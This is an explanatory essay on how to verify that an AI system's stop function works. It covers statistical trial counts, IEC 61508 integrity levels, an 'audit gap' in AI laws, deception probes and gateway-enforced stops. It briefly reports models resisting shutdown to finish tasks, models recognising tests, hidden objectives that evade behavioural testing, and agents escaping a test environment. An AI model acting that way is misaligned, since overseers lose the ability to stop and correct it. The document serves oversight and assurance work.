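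### How many times to press the button

When an assessor does rely on trials, simple mathematics shows how much they prove. Suppose a stop function fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one trial doesn't affect another. The probability that it works n times in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this probability is 5% or less, a run of n successes would be surprising for a function that fails at rate p. The assessor can then claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives the number of trials needed:

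n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a failure rate of one in 1,000 (p = 0.001), the division gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the assessor needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For small p, n is approximately 3/p.

A few successful tests prove little about how reliably a stop function works. At 95% confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and twenty in a row rule out only rates above about 14%, so the stop function could still fail one time in eight.

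The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a function that passes is good. Suppose 1,000 companies submit stop functions, of which 950 never fail and 50 fail once in 100 presses on average. A test of 100 presses would let through about 18 of the 50 faulty functions, and a test of 299 presses would let through two or three. The number of faulty functions that receive a certificate therefore depends on how many are submitted, as well as on the length of the test.

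If the assessor decided beforehand to allow one failure, the test needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. If a trial fails and the company repairs the fault, it has a new version of the software, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

Tests on this scale are realistic for important equipment. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, a computer-based protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Testers put the system through 5,000 simulated emergencies, aiming to show with 99% confidence that its failure rate was below one in 1,000. Showing this requires 4,603 trials without a failure.

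### The failure bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC's overview of the standard (2022) lists emergency shutdown systems first among the standard's typical uses. The standard separates what a safety function must do from how reliably it must do it. In the overview's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and this must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop button but does not specify a response time or a reliability figure.

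The standard groups reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works only when someone or something calls on it, the highest acceptable failure rate is one divided by the risk reduction. In this table, the last column applies the formula above to the weakest function in each band:

| Level | Risk reduction factor | Failure rate per use | Failure-free trials to show entry to the band, at 95% confidence |
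|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If each trial takes ten minutes, because testers must restart the loan system and check every open application, 2,995 trials take three weeks of continuous work, and the 29,956 trials for SIL 4 take almost seven months. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

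A company that presses its stop button 2,995 times can't claim SIL 3 on that basis alone, because the standard also has requirements for how people specify, design and change the system. These requirements address systematic failures, such as those caused by a wrong specification or a software error. Unlike a worn relay, which fails at random, a software error produces the same failure every time the same conditions occur.

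IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in factories and chemical plants. The main cause was the specification in 44% of them and changes made after the system entered service in another 20%. The study is small and old, and it doesn't cover AI. But pressing a stop button 3,000 times can't reveal that the specification omitted the letter program, and AI products probably change far more often than chemical plants do.

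Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* distinguishes two measures of failure. The probability of failure on demand suits functions that activate only when required. A log runs continuously, so it needs a different measure, and engineers usually count failures per hour for such functions.

Testers can collect a large sample of log entries quickly, but it may be weak evidence of a low loss rate because lost entries tend to come together. A log may lose nothing for months and then lose everything for an hour because its storage is full. Suppose a fleet of 200 agents takes 100 actions a second in total, producing 300,000 entries in 50 minutes, and an independent record shows that the log lost none of them. The formula then gives a loss rate below one in 100,000, but only by treating each entry as a separate trial. Because the entries all come from the same 50 minutes, they may amount to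 little more than one trial.

### When the trials don't resemble the emergency

The formula assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* calls such a process "memoryless", with a failure probability that stays constant over a product's service life however often people use it. The average failure measure in IEC 61508, by contrast, is mainly for hardware that people inspect and repair.

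Applying these methods to software was difficult well before language models. An annex to IEC 61508 gives advice on doing so, but *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls that advice "sparse and sometimes misleading". The annex is only informative, so a company can conform to the standard without following the advice.

Tests during ordinary operation can also understate how often a stop function fails in an emergency. Suppose a stop function normally fails once in 10,000 uses, but fails one time in five when its server is overloaded. If the server is overloaded 1% of the time, the failure rate in tests at random moments will be about 0.2%. But people press stop when something has gone wrong. If half of all emergencies involve an overloaded server, the function will fail in about 10% of emergencies, almost 50 times the rate in the tests.

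Extra trials don't reveal a fault unless they include the conditions that trigger it. If the 50 faulty stop functions in the earlier example failed only when storage was full, and no tester filled it, all 50 would pass a test of a million presses.

The assumption of a constant failure rate doesn't hold across updates. If a company changes its model or the surrounding software every week, customers will no longer be using the tested version when a three-week test ends. The company could run three test copies at once and finish just as the next update is due, but it would probably do better to keep the stop function separate, so that most updates don't affect it. It would then need to repeat only the tests of the connection between the stop function and the rest of the system.

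Unlike a brake, a learned system may also behave differently because it is being tested. A language model's input can contain signs of a test, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with shutdown to finish a task, and the rate varied greatly between models and with the wording of their instructions. A single failure rate for obeying stop instructions therefore means little outside the conditions of the test.

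### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu argue that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model lacks a hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during the test produces the same results as a model without one. They cite research in which models distinguished tests from real use.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough to measure bias or robustness, and to show that a model has a particular ability. They argue that the tests fall short when the claim is that a model lacks some behaviour, such as "this model doesn't deceive its users". A safety claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", which means that an independent party can't reproduce the check or that the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the results.

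Their "audit gap" is the distance between the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators routinely have. They measure both on a scale of five levels:

| Level of access | What the evaluator can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's outputs, through its normal interface |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation as well |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal workings, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure environment |
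| White-box | The full weights, training data and training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a government body can obtain through its legal powers |

A green rating means that evaluators already have the access they need, and amber that special arrangements could provide it. Red means that the necessary access isn't in use on any large scale. Seth and Sankarapu applied these ratings to 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments:

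| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the AI Act; California's SB 53; the vetoed SB 1047 |
| Amber | 16 | Article 55 of the AI Act, on the most capable general-purpose models; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Green and amber | 1 | Singapore's framework for generative AI and its AI Verify testing toolkit |
| Unrated | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

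SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Singapore did best because its AI Verify framework mostly measures properties that tests can establish, such as robustness to specified inputs.

The red rating for Articles 14, 16 and 43 seems the most relevant to stop functions, but it is weak evidence about them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the instrument's text, and this row wasn't one of them. Their example from Article 14 is the duty to enable overseers to interpret a system's output correctly, for which the Act gives no measure of accuracy. It is much easier to test whether a stop button works, and a single rating for all three articles doesn't show that important difference.

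Some ratings are also inconsistent. SB 53 and South Korea's Act both assume behavioural access and documentation, yet one is rated red and the other amber. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy is rated amber without any access level. The paper is also wrong that SB 53 has no civil penalties, since the law allows up to $1 million per violation. The colours therefore depend heavily on which claims Seth and Sankarapu attribute to each law.

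Their main finding holds despite these problems. None of the instruments comes with enough access to verify everything it covers, even if five of the disputed ratings are changed. But almost any broad safety law would fail this test, because it is likely to cover at least one property that nobody can fully verify.

Regulators may also have left this gap deliberately. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that laws in other fields often require a documented process because absolute proof is impossible. But they argue that AI laws make stronger claims than such a process can support. They consider aircraft and medical devices easier cases because engineers better understand how these products fail, and physics or chemistry limits what the products can do.

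One proposal is to let evaluators look inside models, at first in a voluntary pilot. They could use a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of traits such as deception. In one study cited in the proposal, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe with those rates checking a million answers would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. It would be useful for choosing which answers to investigate, but a poor trigger for an automatic stop.

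The pilot would combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. The pass marks would be set beforehand, and the result would be published even if the model failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments of this kind are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They regard the full set of checks as an aspiration for models with more than 405 billion. They consider probes a promising way to detect hidden properties but don't want lawmakers to require the method yet.

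### A stop outside the model

This evidence is unnecessary if a stop function works without the model's cooperation. ISO/IEC describes a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the control, so by this definition an AI system doesn't control itself.

The agent's requests reach the bank through a gateway, which is part of the manufacturer's software. If the gateway enforces the stop, an assessor has to establish that it rejects every payment request from the agent within one second of the stop. This is a claim about an ordinary program, so the assessor doesn't have to establish that the model will accept being stopped in every future situation.

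The assessor can test the gateway without the model by substituting a simple program that sends thousands of requests, in every format the gateway accepts, and continues after the stop. The results don't depend on what a model learned in training or whether it recognised the test. At two seconds per trial, 2,995 trials take less than two hours. The assessor can repeat them with the server overloaded and the connection interrupted, then compare the gateway's log with the bank's own list of payments.

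Seth and Sankarapu discuss a similar reply to their argument, that developers can deploy a model in a way that keeps the risk low even if the model has harmful aims. They correctly object that evidence for this holds only as long as the deployment stays the same. They also object that many laws concern the model itself, but this objection is weak for stop buttons, because Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt the system, and the gateway is part of the system.

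The reply assumes that the agent has no route around the gateway. That is also a claim of absence, and it can be false, as when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026. But it is easier to check than a claim about a model's objectives, because an assessor can list the agent's passwords and network connections, and the manufacturer can block every connection that isn't on the list.

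A simple substitute program also won't look for weaknesses as cleverly as a capable agent might, so some trials should instruct the real agent to get around the stop. A team from outside the company should design these trials. If the agent succeeds, the company knows the stop can be bypassed, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the stop works, because the agent may not have tried its best or a later model may be more capable.

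An external stop is a less complete solution when stopping safely takes skill. The manufacturer can leave unpaid invoices in a queue, but a car travelling at 130 km/h needs something to steer it to the side of the road. If that fallback is also a learned system, the assessor has to test it in rain, at night and in heavy traffic, and faces the same uncertainty about untested conditions.

### How standards could narrow the gap

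In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (February 2026), Bisconti and Galisai describe current ways of evaluating AI as immature and note that small changes in data can cause large drops in performance. They still argue that standards are necessary, because without them every provider would invent its own proof and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch.

They propose a more realistic definition of reproducibility. A standard should require the measured property to stay stable when conditions vary within stated limits, rather than require identical outputs. Testers would first measure the system in a fixed configuration, then change the load, inputs and hardware, and report how much the results varied, with confidence intervals.

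The assessor could test the loan system's stop function under 12 conditions, such as full storage, a lost connection and a half-installed update. If the stop worked in all 299 trials of each condition, the assessor could say for any one condition, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. This would take 3,588 trials, 20% more than the 2,995 needed to show a lower failure rate in a single condition. The wider test would be more informative for most buyers. The 95% confidence also applies to the claim for all 12 conditions together, because a stop that fails at least 1% of the time in any one of them has less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

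Bisconti and Galisai want the provider to specify in advance which updates require a new evaluation, so that it doesn't decide under pressure after each release. For example, a new colour for the stop button might need no test, a new model might need a short one, and a new payment route might need the full series. They also want logs of safety-relevant functions to have synchronised clocks and tamper detection, which would strengthen the evidence about what happened after the sale.

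The provider would collect all this in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and states the remaining risk. An assessor could then challenge a particular step. For example, the provider might claim that staff can stop the loan system in time, and support this with 3,588 trials of the stop button. The assessor could object that each trial started when someone pressed the button, and ask for evidence that staff notice the fault.

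Bisconti and Galisai propose that the general standard define the test methods and that sector standards set the pass marks, because tolerable failure rates differ so much between uses. This is sensible, but it requires more standards, and the general ones are already late. Until a sector has its own standard, each provider will probably choose its own pass mark.

Their proposal narrows the gap mainly by making it visible. Providers would publish a statement of what an evaluation covered and which interactions remain untested, with a schedule for testing them. Providers have an obvious reason to keep the list of untested interactions short, so the assessor should compare it with past incidents and with the conditions that other providers test. If the list includes stopping the loan system halfway through an update, the bank can ask for that test before it signs the contract.
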